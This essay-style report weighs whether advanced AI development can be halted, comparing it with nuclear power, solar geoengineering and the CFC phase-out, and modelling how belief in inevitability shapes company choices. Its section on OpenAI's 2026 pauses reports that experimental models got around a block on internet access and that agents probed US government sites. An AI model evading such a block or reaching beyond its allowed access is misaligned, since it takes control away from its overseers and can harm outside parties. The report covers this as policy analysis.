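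Nuclear power was already a working industry when its opponents organised. In the United States, reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much, largely because regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes during construction. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power* (2023) calculates that the country would save $16 billion a year if better rules made nuclear electricity $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal and a fifth of US electricity (800 million megawatt-hours a year) switched from coal to nuclear. The switch would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution. Italy closed all its reactors by 1990, after a referendum, and Germany closed its last in 2023.

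Politics also changed the cost trend for nuclear power. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* notes that nuclear power at first followed Wright's law, getting cheaper as the industry built more plants. From about 1970, opposition and regulation raised costs directly and left builders with fewer plants to learn from. South Korea still builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost, so physics was not the obstacle.

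But the world as a whole never gave up nuclear power. France gets about 70% of its electricity from it, and China and India are building many reactors. Even American restraint may not last, because technology firms now back a nuclear revival to power their data centres (Carnegie Endowment, *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance*, 2025).

Neither case comes very close to AI:

| | Solar geoengineering | Nuclear power | Advanced AI |
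|---|---|---|---|
| Who has held back | Every large country | Some countries | Individual companies, briefly |
| Who gains from going ahead | Mostly the public | Power companies and the public | AI companies and their customers |
| Industry when opposition began | None | New | Already large |
| How easily outsiders can spot a violation | Easily, at full scale | Easily | Less easily, since data centres have many uses |

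The second row shows the most important difference. AI Impacts thinks the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation is that it's unclear who would have profited, but AI companies know how they would profit. AI may also require stricter control. Two reactors are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so a ban on reactors that most countries obey removes most of the danger. But a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone.

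The phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants and spray-can gases that damage the ozone layer, is a closer match to a worldwide halt. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, by AI Impacts, lists it as a plausible case that the group has not yet investigated. Governments agreed in 1987 to limit these profitable chemicals and eventually ended nearly all production. But manufacturers could sell substitutes, whereas AI companies have no equally profitable substitute for better AI.

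### OpenAI stops twice

A leading developer has paused some of its work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. One reason was a July security incident involving OpenAI's models and the AI company Hugging Face, and another was early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its monitoring and the isolation of its research systems. At publication, its largest planned run was still on hold, and the company reported "great cost and delays" to its research.

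OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, this time pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models after experimental models found a way around a block on internet access. Training resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems emerge.

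A company can therefore stop valuable work despite strong competition, at least for a few weeks. Its rivals did not have to do the same. Shortly before the August announcement, Anthropic argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

Stops this short hardly affect the wider trend. If the two pauses had halted all progress at every company for their combined 25 days, time horizons would be about 12% shorter, assuming they double every 131 days. The real effect was probably much smaller, since other companies carried on. A year-long halt by everyone would leave time horizons at about a seventh of what they would otherwise have been. OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence of whether such a halt is possible, because the company wanted to fix particular faults and then continue.

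The people with some of the shortest forecasts think a longer halt is possible. Lifland and colleagues predict a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 only if there is "no substantial deliberate slowdown". They call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and they published their forecast partly to persuade people to change what they are doing.

### When belief in inevitability is self-fulfilling

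A company's willingness to stop may depend on whether it expects others to stop too. Suppose that a joint halt is worth 10 points to a company, halting alone is worth −5, and carrying on is worth 0 whatever the others do. If the company sees a 50% chance that the others will join, halting is worth 2.5 points on average, so it halts. If it comes to believe that AI is unstoppable and lowers its estimate to 20%, halting is worth −2 points on average, so it carries on. When every company reasons this way, the halt fails, even though all of them would have preferred a joint halt.

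The belief matters less if a company would gain more than 10 points by continuing while its rivals stop. It would then continue even if it were sure that they would stop, and only inspections and penalties could make it stop too. Much of the disagreement about inevitability is about which of these situations AI companies and governments are in.

Talk of inevitability can discourage the public in a similar way. Discover's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* objects that such talk makes opponents of AI look as hopeless as the hand weavers who resisted mechanical looms. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* adds that predicting an inevitable future can bring lecture fees and book contracts. Mechanize has a more direct interest because it sells automation. These motives are a reason for suspicion, but they don't show that the prediction is false.

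Dafoe replies that people who want to shape history should not start from "a naive model of what's possible". Campaigners who spend years seeking a ban that never comes have less time for safety research or for rules that governments would accept. A careful company that stops alone may lose the lead to a careless one. False hope of a worldwide halt is harmful in these ways even if a halt would be better than any alternative.

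The signs from 2026 are mixed. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for a slowdown, and OpenAI says it will promote international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. President Trump agreed with Xi Jinping in September to share information on AI dangers, but Condon reports that Trump then ruled out "putting on brakes" because the United States was ahead of China.

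People who can't stop a technology may still be able to change the order in which its parts arrive. Dafoe gives the example of seat belts, which engineers could have invented before cars. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago disagrees with Mechanize and argues that such steering is achievable. Dafoe supports this approach for AI safety but warns that it often achieves less than it seems to, because companies need controllable products and would have paid for some of the same research anyway, perhaps two years later. But two years would matter a lot if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027.
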